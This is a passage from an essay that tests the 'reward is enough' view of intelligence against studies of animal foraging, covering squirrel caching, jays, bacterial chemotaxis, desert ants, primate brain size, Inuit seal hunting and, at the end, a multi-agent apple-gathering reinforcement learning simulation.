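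Finding ten nuts in an enclosure after twelve days is much easier than finding a winter's supply in the wild. Wild squirrels may spread their nuts over an area a hundred times as large as the enclosure and leave them for eight or nine months. Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* describes a later experiment in which grey squirrels remembered up to 24 sites for up to two months. That is still far fewer than thousands of sites, so squirrels may rely partly on cruder habits to get through the winter.

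Chickadees, small North American birds that store seeds, do use such habits. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* reports that chickadees in an arena with many hiding places remembered individual sites, but each bird also had favourite areas and tended to use nearby sites. A bird that always stores food in the same few areas has less to remember. This resembles the squirrel that buries every nut at the foot of the nearest tree, except that the chickadees combine the habit with memory.

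### Sorting nuts by kind

People remember a long number more easily when they split it into blocks, which psychologists call chunking. Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*, asked whether squirrels do something similar by burying each kind of nut in its own area. They studied 45 wild fox squirrels on the University of California, Berkeley campus. In each session they gave a squirrel 16 nuts to bury, normally four each of almonds, hazelnuts, pecans and walnuts, and mapped the burial sites by GPS. Some squirrels got the nuts in runs of one kind, and others got them mixed. Some had to return to one spot for each new nut, while others received the next nut wherever they had just buried the last.

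The squirrels sorted their nuts only when all the nuts came from one spot, though Delgado and Jacobs had expected them to do so whatever the order. When the next nut appeared beside the last burial, the squirrels seemed to follow a simpler rule of avoiding ground they had already used in that session. As a result, the areas for at least three kinds overlapped when the nuts were mixed. Delgado and Jacobs had expected that condition to demand the most memory, so sorting should have been most useful there. They suggest that a squirrel without a fixed starting point may fall back on the simpler rule, or that sorting may require too much running about when similar nuts turn up far apart.

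Weight may explain part of the sorting. When nuts came in runs, the areas for the two heavy kinds overlapped by about 52 per cent, against 12 per cent for the two light kinds, although this difference disappeared when the nuts were mixed. The study is good evidence that squirrels organise their stores, but it did not check whether they recovered the nuts they had sorted. So far, the evidence that sorting helps them remember is indirect. It comes from experiments with rats, which collect their favourite foods from a maze in fewer visits when each food is always in the same places.

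### Jumping from a branch that bends

Silver and colleagues argued that moving around to collect nuts is hard because no two branches are alike. Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021), in *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, measured how wild fox squirrels cope with this. A squirrel that walks further out on a branch has a shorter gap to cross, but the branch bends more and absorbs more of the squirrel's push. The researchers built three artificial branches of equal thickness and different stiffness, so the squirrels could not judge the bend by thickness. The squirrels jumped earlier from the bendier branches. In the model that best fitted their choices, bending counted about six times as much as distance.

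On the stiffer branches, the squirrels took off from a wide range of places, which Hunt and colleagues interpreted as a range of launch points that were good enough. But always walking to the tip would have been a poor rule on a bendy branch, so being able to sense the branch and adjust to it seems almost necessary for moving through the canopy.

In a second experiment, five squirrels jumped repeatedly from a steel beam almost three times as bendy as anything in the first. They missed the ideal landing height by up to half a body length at first, but improved within five jumps, mainly by changing their take-off speed. None fell, because they could swing over or under the perch and hold on. In a third experiment, they surprised the researchers by pushing off a vertical wall in mid-air on the longer jumps, usually to slow down before landing.

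Five jumps is very little practice, but Hunt and colleagues describe this learning as recalibrating control the squirrel already has. They suggest that its physical capabilities may be innate, while it probably learns how branches behave by trial and error. The experiment shows how quickly a skilled jumper adapts, but not how much trial and error an animal with no initial ability would need to become one.

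### Thieves and fake burials

The squirrel in *Reward is enough* bluffs about where its nuts are, and real grey squirrels do something that looks like bluffing. A squirrel digs a hole, vigorously covers it and leaves with the nut still in its teeth. Michael Steele of Wilkes University and colleagues studied this behaviour, which they call deceptive caching, in a 2008 paper. Their experiments included 500 observational trials, according to Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels*. People watched squirrels bury acorns and then tried to find the acorns. When the squirrel had made fake burials, the searchers succeeded only one time in ten, and a successful search took more than twice as long as usual, according to *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008). After people stole from them, squirrels tended to switch to fake burials, hide nuts in awkward places or eat them on the spot.

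The experiments do not establish that the squirrels deliberately mislead onlookers, although Northern Woodlands concludes that they do. The searchers were people, who cannot smell a buried acorn as a squirrel can, so a fake hole may fool them more than it fools a real thief. A squirrel could also benefit from digging fake holes without thinking about what a rival believes. It could inherit a tendency to dig more of them after a theft, or learn that its nuts last longer when it does. Steele's team considered it too early to say that the squirrels were deceiving others deliberately.

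The behaviour also varies from place to place. In Pennsylvania the squirrels faked burials before hiding the nut, while in Connecticut Sylvia Halkin and her students usually saw them cover empty ground after hiding it. Field researchers in Britain have not seen squirrels mislead each other this way, though squirrels there do space their nuts further apart and turn their backs when other squirrels are near. Halkin asks whether squirrels learn the trick from each other, discover it by trial and error or inherit a predisposition to it, but nobody has answered the question yet.

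Whether a squirrel needs any such trick depends on how much the thieves take. Newman gives an estimate that some squirrels lose as much as 25 per cent of their stored food to their own species. A squirrel that needed 3,000 nuts could make up for that by burying 4,000, without any social skill. But other estimates, which cover many species that store food, range from 2 to 30 per cent a day. Even at 2 per cent a day, only about 13 per cent of a hoard would be left after a hundred days if the squirrel itself ate none of it, so the squirrel would have to bury seven or eight times what it needed. It could also steal, which requires a good sense of smell more than an ability to bluff. Some biologists argue that storing food can be worthwhile despite heavy theft because the victims are thieves themselves and recover elsewhere much of what they lose.

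### What jays remember and expect

In a harder test, reported in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (1998), Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays store peanuts in one place and wax worms in another, about five days apart. The birds returned either four hours or about five days after storing the worms. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts. Birds that had learned that worms rot went to the worm sites after four hours but to the peanut sites after five days. Birds that had only found fresh worms chose the worm sites after either delay. The experimenters had removed all the food before the test, so smell could not have guided the choice. The jays must have kept some record of what they had stored, where, and how long ago.

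In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether jays can also provide for the future. Over several days, each jay spent some mornings in a room where it got breakfast and others in a room where it didn't. Then, one evening, the jays unexpectedly received nuts that they could store in either room, and they stored more in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room always provided peanuts in the morning and the other dog food, and the jays tended to stock each room with the food it lacked.

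A jay may not need to relive the past or imagine tomorrow's hunger to produce these results. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) describes simulated birds that can reproduce the results of 28 published experiments on memory and planning without imagining anything. They have levels of hunger, a memory that links foods with places and keeps track of age, and a learning rule that strengthens whichever ways of storing and searching have been rewarded. This supports reward as an explanation, because the simulated birds are reinforcement learners. However, it weakens the case for the step to general intelligence, since behaviour that looks like foresight may need only a purpose-built memory and some learned associations.

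### Does a jay know what a thief knows?

In a 2001 experiment described in Scientific American's *Research Finds Thieving Birds More Distrustful than Honest Ones*, Nathan Emery and Clayton gave 21 scrub jays worms to hide in trays of sand, sometimes in private and sometimes in front of another bird. Jays that had stolen food before were more likely to move their worms later if another bird had been watching. The review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that jays that had never stolen did not do this, and it credits the thieves with using their own knowledge of stealing. On that reading, a jay projects its own experience onto another bird, which would be an early form of theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others.

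Stress might produce the same behaviour. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) describes a simulated bird that cannot represent what another bird knows. When a rival is watching, the bird becomes stressed, which increases its drive to store food. Stress also disturbs its memory, so it later looks for food in the wrong places, and failing to find it adds to the stress. When it does find food, it digs it up and buries it elsewhere only because of this drive. The simulated bird moved its food in much the same pattern as real jays, including moving more after being watched, especially by a dominant rival.

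The simulation shows that the pattern alone cannot prove theory of mind, but a follow-up study of real jays went against the model. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* (2013) repeated the finding that jays prefer to move food that another bird watched them hide, but found no evidence that having food stolen stressed them into storing more. That removes one simple explanation and leaves others. For example, a jay might have learned from its own raids that food hidden in front of another bird tends to disappear.

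Later research on Eurasian jays gives reason for more caution. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers* (Legg and Clayton, 2014) reported that these birds hide food where a watching jay cannot easily see it. A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food is also less interested in stealing that food. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* (2017) reported that storing birds appeared to take advantage of this by hiding more of the food the watcher was tired of.

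In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) then described five experiments, some of them repeats of the earlier ones. They found little sign that the jays responded to what a watcher could see, what it wanted, or both together. Clayton, an author of the earlier papers reporting the effects, was also an author of this one. Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, say the result shows that the jays fail to take a rival's view and desire into account. That is a little too strong, since failing to detect an effect in one group of captive birds does not prove that no jay has the ability. But anyone who cites food-storing birds to show that a simple food goal produces an understanding of other minds is now relying on disputed evidence.

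### A memory for nuts, or a memory for anything?

A good memory for buried food would be little evidence of general intelligence if it worked only for buried food. *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* (2025) notes that many biologists think food-storing species have evolved a specialised spatial memory. Comparisons between related birds suggest that any advantage is narrow. In touchscreen tests, coal tits, which store food, remembered a location for longer than great tits, which do not, but were no better at remembering several locations at once or telling close locations apart.

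Species that depend less on stored food also have a lasting memory for where they hid it. Clark's nutcrackers, pinyon jays, scrub jays and Mexican jays differ in how much they rely on stored seeds. In *Long-term spatial memory in four seed-caching corvid species*, Bednekoff, Balda and colleagues (1997) tested all four between 10 and 250 days after the birds hid food, and all four did better than chance at finding it.

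Squirrels use some of their skills for tasks other than burying food. Jacobs and Liman cite an experiment in which captive grey squirrels learned to find seeds in covered dishes, relying more on a dish's position than on its colour or smell. Their memory for places therefore also works for food they did not hide. Grey squirrels can learn on a touch screen which of two colours brings a reward, and then learn the new rule when the reward switches to the other colour. They also remembered how to solve a food puzzle after almost two years and quickly applied the technique to a redesigned version, according to the University of Exeter's *Squirrels have long memory for problem solving*.

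This is transfer, but only between similar tasks, from one way of getting at food to another. It also doesn't show where the ability came from. A squirrel might be good at puzzles because its ancestors stored nuts, or because they lived in trees, ate many kinds of food and had to open hard shells. To test whether squirrels learn anything general from storing nuts, researchers would have to raise some with nuts to bury and others without, then compare them on tasks unrelated to storage.

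### What a squirrel is born with

The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt took five young red squirrels from the nest and raised them by hand without anything solid to handle. When they were eight to ten weeks old, he gave them their first items to store, and they immediately went through the whole burying sequence. He described the experiments in *Angeborenes und Erworbenes im Verhalten einiger Säuger* (1963; "the innate and the acquired in the behaviour of some mammals").

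He raised 13 more squirrels in the same way and gave them something to store, but no earth to bury it in. All of them tried to push the item into the bare floor with their noses, always at the foot of something upright. Three completed the whole sequence, making the motions of sweeping soil over the nut and patting it down while it lay in plain view. The squirrels could not have learned these movements through practice, imitation or reward, and they kept making them although the movements achieved nothing.

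The timing is further evidence that evolution built in the urge to bury nuts. A squirrel born in spring has to bury nuts in its first autumn, before it has known a winter. However good it is at learning from hunger, it has not yet had the hunger that would teach it to store. Squirrels also do not start storing until they are full, so Jacobs and Liman had to feed theirs 10 to 15 shelled nuts before each trial. If a squirrel's reward is relief from hunger, as Silver and colleagues suppose, burying a nut brings no reward at the time, and the benefit may be months away.

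Learning matters as well. Young tits drop the seeds they are trying to hide, or dig them up and eat them at once, but they get better with practice. The scrub jays in Emery and Clayton's experiment needed experience stealing other birds' food before they began to move their own. A squirrel can't inherit the locations of its nuts, so it has to learn each site in a single visit, perhaps thousands of times in a season. These animals inherit the movements and the urge to store food, and probably a readiness to remember places, but they learn about particular places, branches and rivals from experience.

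### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's zebra

Sutton returned to squirrels in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is only a thin layer on top. He supported his view that AI should learn from experience by pointing to animals, which learn from the consequences of what they do, without a teacher to show them the right answers.

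Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied a few days later in a blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts*. He pointed out that a newborn zebra can run within tens of minutes of birth, which it could not do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. He thinks evolution gives an animal's brain a powerful starting point, so animals are not examples of learning from scratch. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, and he regards training on human text as a crude substitute for it.

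The evidence from Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels supports Karpathy's factual claims. Squirrels that have had no chance to learn how to bury food can perform the full sequence at the first opportunity. Hunt's jumping squirrels and Emery and Clayton's jays did learn, but they relied heavily on abilities they already had. Karpathy's argument would still go too far if it implied that animals learn little that matters. A squirrel born with perfect burying movements but unable to learn locations would lose the advantage that Jacobs and Liman measured, and it might starve when snow covered the ground.

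*Reward is enough* allows for innate knowledge, so it can already account for squirrels that store nuts before their first winter. It also predicts that learned knowledge will matter more, relative to innate knowledge, as environments become richer and lives longer. Sutton and Karpathy could therefore agree about all the squirrel behaviour described here and still disagree about machines. If evolution mostly provides a general ability to learn, engineers might write a comparable algorithm and have it learn the rest from reward. If evolution instead provides thousands of specific settings, such as an urge to dig at the foot of upright objects, a machine rewarded only for being full in January would have to discover them itself or get them from somewhere else.

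Sutton's remark is harder to test because it is about understanding squirrels, not about what a food reward can produce. A complete explanation of a squirrel would have to cover its inherited abilities too, so Karpathy's zebra does not refute Sutton's remark. But the experiments give little support to "almost all the way". The animals remembered places, adjusted their movements quickly and guarded their food. Human intelligence includes these abilities too, but the animals used them almost entirely to get and keep food. People also take up goals unrelated to food, and none of these experiments tested whether a squirrel could.

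## Why bacteria, ants and human hunters pursue food with different minds

Squirrels and jays have brains, but many creatures find food without one. If finding food required broad abilities, every creature that finds food would have them, including those without brains.

### Bacteria and slime moulds

*Salmonella* bacteria swim towards certain sugars and amino acids, although they are too small to sense directly where the food lies. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that the concentration of food at a bacterium's two ends may differ by only one part in 10,000 where food thins out gradually with distance. There may be only about 60 food molecules near each end, and that number varies by about 13 per cent by chance.

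Macnab and Koshland found that bacteria sense changes in concentration by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a short time ago. They built a mixing device that changed the concentration all around the bacteria in about a fifth of a second. After that, the concentration was the same everywhere, so a bacterium that compared its front with its back would have found no difference, but the bacteria still responded. After a sudden rise in serine, an amino acid, they swam in unusually straight lines, in some cases for minutes. After a sudden fall, they tumbled and changed direction erratically, and took about twelve seconds to return to normal.

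That comparison is enough to bring a bacterium to food. Each tumble points it in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising and more often while it is falling. The bacterium therefore travels further towards the food than away from it, without ever representing where the food is.

The memory involved is tiny. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that *E. coli*, another bacterium, weights what it sensed in the past second positively and what it sensed in the three seconds before that negatively, and responds to the difference. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that the memory consists of chemical tags that enzymes add to and remove from the cell's receptors. Mutants with defects in this tagging do not make the short-term comparison.

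A bacterium has four of the six abilities that Silver and colleagues attribute to their squirrel: perception, memory, motor control and, in their broad sense of the word, knowledge. But the bacterium's memory covers only one quantity, for about four seconds. Saying that finding food takes memory is not very informative unless we also say how much memory, and of what.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that spreads out to search for food, then shrinks to a network of tubes connecting the food it has found. In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) laid out 36 pieces of food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo and placed a slime mould at Tokyo. It formed its network in about 26 hours, according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*. Tero and colleagues then compared this network with the region's railways.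 The first two measures in the table are relative to the shortest possible network linking all the cities.

| | Railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | about 1.8 | 1.75 on average |
| Average distance between cities | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Single breaks that cut off part of the network | 4% | 14% to 20% |

The railways withstand a break better, but otherwise the two networks perform about equally well. No part of the slime mould has a plan of the whole network. Fluid streams through its tubes, and those with a strong flow widen while those with a weak flow narrow and eventually disappear. Tero and colleagues simulated this rule and found settings that produced networks with more protection against breaks, for their length, than either the slime mould's or the railways.

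The comparison somewhat overstates the slime mould's achievement, because railway engineers have to deal with mountains, landowners and timetables, while the slime mould only had to link pieces of food on a flat dish. In some trials the experimenters represented mountains and lakes with bright light, which slime moulds avoid. Natural selection also had a very long time to find a rule that balances short networks against robust ones. But the experiment shows that an agent can solve what looks like a planning problem without planning.

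### The ant on the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon imagined an ant crossing a beach. Its winding path would be hard to describe, but the ant might be following only a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around whatever it cannot climb. The path is complicated mainly because the beach is. Simon suspected that people's behaviour also looks complex largely because their surroundings are.

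Simon's ant shows that a simple agent with a simple goal can behave in complicated ways when its environment is complicated, so we can't infer a complicated mind from a complicated environment alone. To learn what the agent can do, we have to examine how it produces its behaviour, or put it somewhere its rules no longer work.

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for food on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks, and may go more than a hundred metres from its nest. Once it finds food, it runs home in a nearly straight line. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ant keeps a running estimate of the direction and distance back to the nest. It gets direction from the sky, the wind and the Earth's magnetic field, and distance mainly from its steps. When biologists lengthened ants' legs with bristles after the outward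 journey, the ants ran about 50% too far before they started looking for the nest.

Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, found that the ant estimates its way home with a simple approximation instead of adding up the legs of its journey exactly, as a human navigator would. Its errors are small enough that it usually gets home.

The method can also fail completely. Voegeli and colleagues describe how an ant picked up at a feeding site and set down right beside its own nest entrance hurries away in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. It does this even though it can smell the nest and other ants are running in and out of the hole. The estimate returns to zero only once the ant has been inside the nest.

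But these ants are more capable than Simon's. Voegeli and colleagues trained ants, in channels that hid the surroundings, to visit two feeders, one 4.5 metres from the nest and the other 5.7 metres away at a 45-degree angle to the first. Then they removed the feeders and let each ant into a new channel where the first feeder had been. The channel led straight towards the second feeder's place in one direction and away from it in the other. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the side where the second feeder had been, though they had never travelled between the feeders. Ants that knew only one feeder split almost evenly, eight to the left and nine to the right.

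Psychologists have often treated new shortcuts like this as a sign of a mental map, but Voegeli and colleagues argue that the ants need only two stored estimates, one for each feeder, and a way of combining them. Other evidence suggests that ants do not have a general map. *Ant Navigation* describes ants that had to walk to a feeder by one route and home by another, and concludes that they learned two one-way routes. A person who had walked the same loop could find the way home from a familiar spot on the outward path.

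### What complexity does to minds

In *Naturalism and teleology* (2012), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". This is a claim about what cognition is for, which is weaker than a claim about when it will appear. It therefore doesn't establish that one goal in a rich world is enough to produce intelligence, though it seems to favour that view over Simon's. Many animals that would benefit from flying have no wings, even though the function of wings is flight.

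In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon finds support for the thesis even among bacteria. Microbiologists accept that species with more complex surroundings tend to have more signalling proteins, the molecules that cells use to detect and respond to changes. Lyon adds that the number of these proteins does not always reliably indicate how complex a bacterium's behaviour is. Anil Seth, who proposes a variation of the thesis, also distinguishes complex behaviour from complex mechanisms. Variable surroundings may favour either or both. This distinction allows for cases like Simon's ant, which has complex behaviour despite its simple mechanism.

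An organism's body also determines which complications matter to it. A bacterium in a forest pond is affected by the chemistry of the water within a few millimetres, but not by hawks, snow or thieving jays. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, object that Godfrey-Smith's thesis may be poorly suited to explaining how animals acquired their bodily organisation. If they are right, a world is demanding partly because an organism has a body that can move through it, eat large things and get eaten. The same forest can therefore be simple for one forager and complicated for another, even though both are looking for sugar.

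A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can answer that these creatures only do well enough. Bacteria get enough sugar to survive and divide, but getting the most possible would take farms and refineries. But this answer doesn't explain what would push anything from doing well enough towards the maximum.

### When to leave a berry bush

One reason to stop short of the maximum is that the last few per cent may be worth very little. A standard problem in foraging biology makes this easy to calculate. The problem is how long an animal should stay at one berry bush before moving to the next, given that each bush yields less as the easy berries run out.

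Suppose that a bush yields 10t/(t + 2) units of food after t minutes, and that the next bush is always 8 minutes away. Over the whole cycle of feeding and walking, the animal gathers

$$R(t) = \frac{10t}{(t+2)(t+8)} = \frac{10}{t + 10 + 16/t}$$

units a minute. This is highest when t + 16/t is lowest, which happens at t = 4.

| Minutes at each bush | Food from each bush | Food per minute, walking included | Share of the best rate |
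|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.370 | 67% |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.500 | 90% |
| 3 | 6.00 | 0.545 | 98% |
| 4 | 6.67 | 0.556 | 100% |
| 6 | 7.50 | 0.536 | 96% |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0.500 | 90% |
| 16 | 8.89 | 0.370 | 67% |

The biologist Eric Charnov gave the general rule, called the marginal value theorem, in 1976. The animal should leave when the bush is yielding food no faster than the average rate it can get over the whole cycle. Here the bush yields 20/(t + 2)² units a minute at time t, which falls to 0.556 after four minutes. To follow Charnov's rule precisely, an animal would need to know its average rate and track how quickly the present bush is running out.

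It would gain little by doing so. Any stay between two and eight minutes brings in at least 90 per cent of the best rate. An animal that always stays four minutes does fairly well even in a different forest. If the bushes are only two minutes apart, the best stay is two minutes, and a four-minute stay still brings in 89 per cent of the best rate. If they are 32 minutes apart, the best stay is eight minutes, and a four-minute stay brings in 93 per cent.

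Some abilities improve foraging much more than others. Suppose half the bushes are empty and the walk between bushes is still 8 minutes. An animal that stays 4 minutes at every bush, full or empty, averages 0.278 units a minute. If it can see that a bush is empty and leave at once, it averages 0.333, which is a fifth more. If it also works out the new best stay at full bushes, about 5.7 minutes, its average rises only to 0.341.

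Even a 2 per cent gain can matter in evolution. If an inherited ability gave its owners 2 per cent more surviving offspring in each generation, they would become about seven times as numerous, relative to the rest, after a hundred generations. But an ability can be useful for a goal and still never evolve, because it also takes energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If a brain that finds the perfect moment to leave uses 3 per cent of an animal's food and brings in only 2 per cent more, selection will favour the animal with the cruder rule.

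The payoff is not always this flat. A squirrel whose stores run out in mid-February instead of March starves, rather than getting 90 per cent of the benefit. Competition can also make the payoff steeper if the first to reach a bush takes everything. A simple food goal is most likely to favour intelligence where small mistakes do serious harm that better decisions could prevent.

### Fruit, company and the primate brain

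Some animals have evolved brains that use a lot of energy, and biologists disagree about whether food was the reason. According to the best-known alternative for primates, the social brain hypothesis, living in groups demanded more intelligence than finding food did. A monkey in a large group has to keep track of allies, rivals and relationships between other monkeys. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 groups of related primate species and found that those with a relatively larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, lived in larger social groups. Extending the trend to humans gave a natural group size of about 150.

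Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham tested the idea on more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They controlled for body size and for how closely the species were related, since closely related species may have similar brains simply through shared ancestry. Diet then predicted brain size, but group size and other measures of social life did not. Fruit-eating primates had larger brains than leaf-eating ones.

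This fits the berry argument well. Leaves are everywhere, but fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so a fruit eater gains more from remembering places and seasons. It may also have to get at food inside a shell or husk. DeCasien and colleagues mention both possibilities, but they also suggest that fruit supplies more of the energy a large brain needs. In that case, a fruit diet might allow a large brain that evolved for some other reason. The correlation doesn't show whether living on fruit requires intelligence or provides the energy for it.

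The result is also less secure than the sample size suggests. Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton (2017) ran similar tests on two large datasets. They too found links between brain size and ecology, and little sign of an effect of group size, but some of their results differed between the datasets, even for the same species. Brain size is also only a rough guide to what an animal can do.

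In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to identify causes rather than correlations. They built a mathematical model in which a growing individual divides its energy between its brain, its reproductive tissue and the rest of its body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it provides skills for obtaining more. The individual faces some mixture of four challenges, which are getting food from nature alone, getting it with others, competing against another individual, and competing as a group against another group. For each mixture, the model predicts what brain and body sizes would evolve.

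The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60 per cent of the challenges people faced were ecological, 30 per cent were cooperative and 10 per cent involved competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and spend less energy on their own brains. González-Forero and Gardner concluded that ecological challenges drove the expansion of the human brain, perhaps with strong help from culture, which lets people keep learning useful skills for longer.

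If this is right, getting food was the largest single part of the explanation, but a difficult environment was not enough. The model also assumes that brain tissue produces skill and that skill brings in energy, which is the link a sceptic would most want tested.

González-Forero revised his explanation in *Evolutionary–developmental dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024). His new model includes both selection and the effects of genes on development, and it reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage. In this model, selection favours more ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs mature, and does not directly favour larger brains. Brains grow larger because the genetic changes that increase the number of follicles late in development also enlarge the brain. The two are linked only under certain conditions, including a challenging ecology and what appears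 to be cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last.

The later account treats the human brain as a by-product, like the spandrels of St Mark's. Hard-to-get food still matters in this account because it changes how bodies develop, not because selection rewarded those who were clever enough to find it. Both accounts are models, and neither is direct evidence of what happened over four million years. A researcher who helped develop the earlier account has since replaced its central step, so the 60 per cent figure is not proof that the need for food selected for human intelligence.

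### How to hunt a seal

Having a large brain is not enough to know how to get food in the Arctic. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Netsilik Inuit hunt seals in winter. A hunter first has to find a breathing hole in the sea ice and check that a seal still uses it. He explores its shape with a curved piece of antler, covers it with snow, and leaves a small opening with a piece of down that will move when a seal comes up. When the down moves, he thrusts his harpoon into the hole without being able to see inside. The harpoon needs a detachable head on a line of sinew, or the seal will escape with it.

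Henrich argues that no individual could work all of this out alone. In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island, where the Netsilik lived. More than a hundred men abandoned their ships in 1848, and all of them died. They had human brains, a desperate need for food and the same environment as people who had fed their families there for generations, but they did not work out the technique. The comparison is imperfect, because disease had probably weakened the men and their group was far larger than a typical group of Inuit hunters.

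The pebble collector had the same trouble with its cart. It had almost no chance of building one when only the full sequence of ten correct choices brought any benefit. If each correct step brings some benefit by itself, and people copy whatever has worked so far, a group that faces five options at each of ten steps can find all ten correct choices in at most 50 trials. Real techniques fall somewhere between these extremes. Copying makes the search possible because each generation can start with what the last one had found.

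Patel put Henrich's argument to Sutton in *Richard Sutton*, the interview that includes the remark about understanding a squirrel. Sutton said he saw it the same way, but that culture was still "a small thing on top of" trial and error and learning to predict. He had argued earlier that infants move their eyes and wave their hands without anyone to copy, and that psychologists don't count imitation among the basic learning processes in animals. He also said that humans were animals before they had language.

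Sutton may be right about the machinery. To copy a seal hunter, a child has to see what the hunter is doing, control a harpoon and notice whether it works, and these abilities are all older than culture. Practice matters too, since nobody learns to throw a harpoon just by watching. But a small addition to the machinery can greatly change the results. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. The children had already spent two years among people, so the tests do not show how much of the difference was inborn.

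A single seal hunter, then, gets much of his ability from other people rather than from his genes or his own rewards. A defender of the simple-goal argument can treat the whole community as the learner, with food as its reward and customs as its memory. Patel allowed for this when he suggested that cultural change might resemble reinforcement learning. On that view, one goal could still have produced the technique, but developing it took many lifetimes, and the people involved also wanted status, company and children. It would not follow that a lone agent with a food reward could do the same.

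### Reproduction as the only criterion

Evolution is the largest example of a simple criterion at work. Natural selection keeps inherited traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and that single criterion produced human intelligence. Strictly speaking, evolution has no goal, because nothing in it represents offspring as something to aim for. But it still supports the argument, because it applies one simple test repeatedly in a very rich environment.

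Selection for reproduction can evidently produce general intelligence, but it usually doesn't. Bacteria have been under this selection for as long as our own ancestors, more than three billion years, and they still find food with a few seconds of memory. Only one of the millions of species alive today builds telescopes. Selection also removes abilities that are no longer worth maintaining. A young sea squirt has a simple brain and swims until it finds a place to settle, then attaches itself for life and breaks down much of its nervous system.

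In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that we can't conclude intelligence isn't very hard to produce just because evolution produced it on Earth. Only intelligent observers can ask the question, and all of them will find that intelligence evolved where they live. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what one will observe.

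Suppose a million planets have simple life. If intelligence evolves on one in ten, 100,000 planets have observers who can look back on their own evolution. If it evolves on one in a million, we should expect about one such planet. In either case, observers find an unbroken line from simple cells to themselves, so finding one in our own past does not tell us whether intelligence evolves often or rarely.

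Not everyone accepts that conclusion. Under the self-indication assumption, one view of how to reason about one's own existence, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, we would then favour easy evolution over hard by 100,000 to one before looking at any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this view and its rivals, and philosophers have not settled which is right.

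Other species provide some evidence that is less affected by the selection effect. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own lineage, but not that it evolved in crows or octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. If both lineages later developed good memories and problem-solving skills, those abilities are probably not extraordinary accidents. The evidence is weaker for traits both lineages inherited, such as nerve cells, because these could have come from one very lucky step in a common ancestor. It also doesn't show how likely a species is to go further and accumulate techniques over generations, as the Netsilik did, since neither crows nor octopuses have done so.

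## Simulated apple gatherers and social behaviour

In a simulation, researchers can choose the reward, the food supply and the number of learning agents, start each agent with random behaviour, and see whether it becomes social once others are present. They can't rerun primate evolution with smaller groups or fruit that is easier to get.

### Two gatherers and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1, then disappears and grows back after a set number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting the other agent twice removes it from the game for a set time, but hits bring no reward.

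Each agent had eight possible actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. It chose between them using a small neural network that estimated how much reward each would lead to. The agents began by acting at random and relied increasingly on these estimates over 40 million training steps.

The researchers measured aggression by counting how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. Agents fired often when apples grew back slowly and less often when apples were plentiful. They also fired more often when a hit removed the rival for longer.

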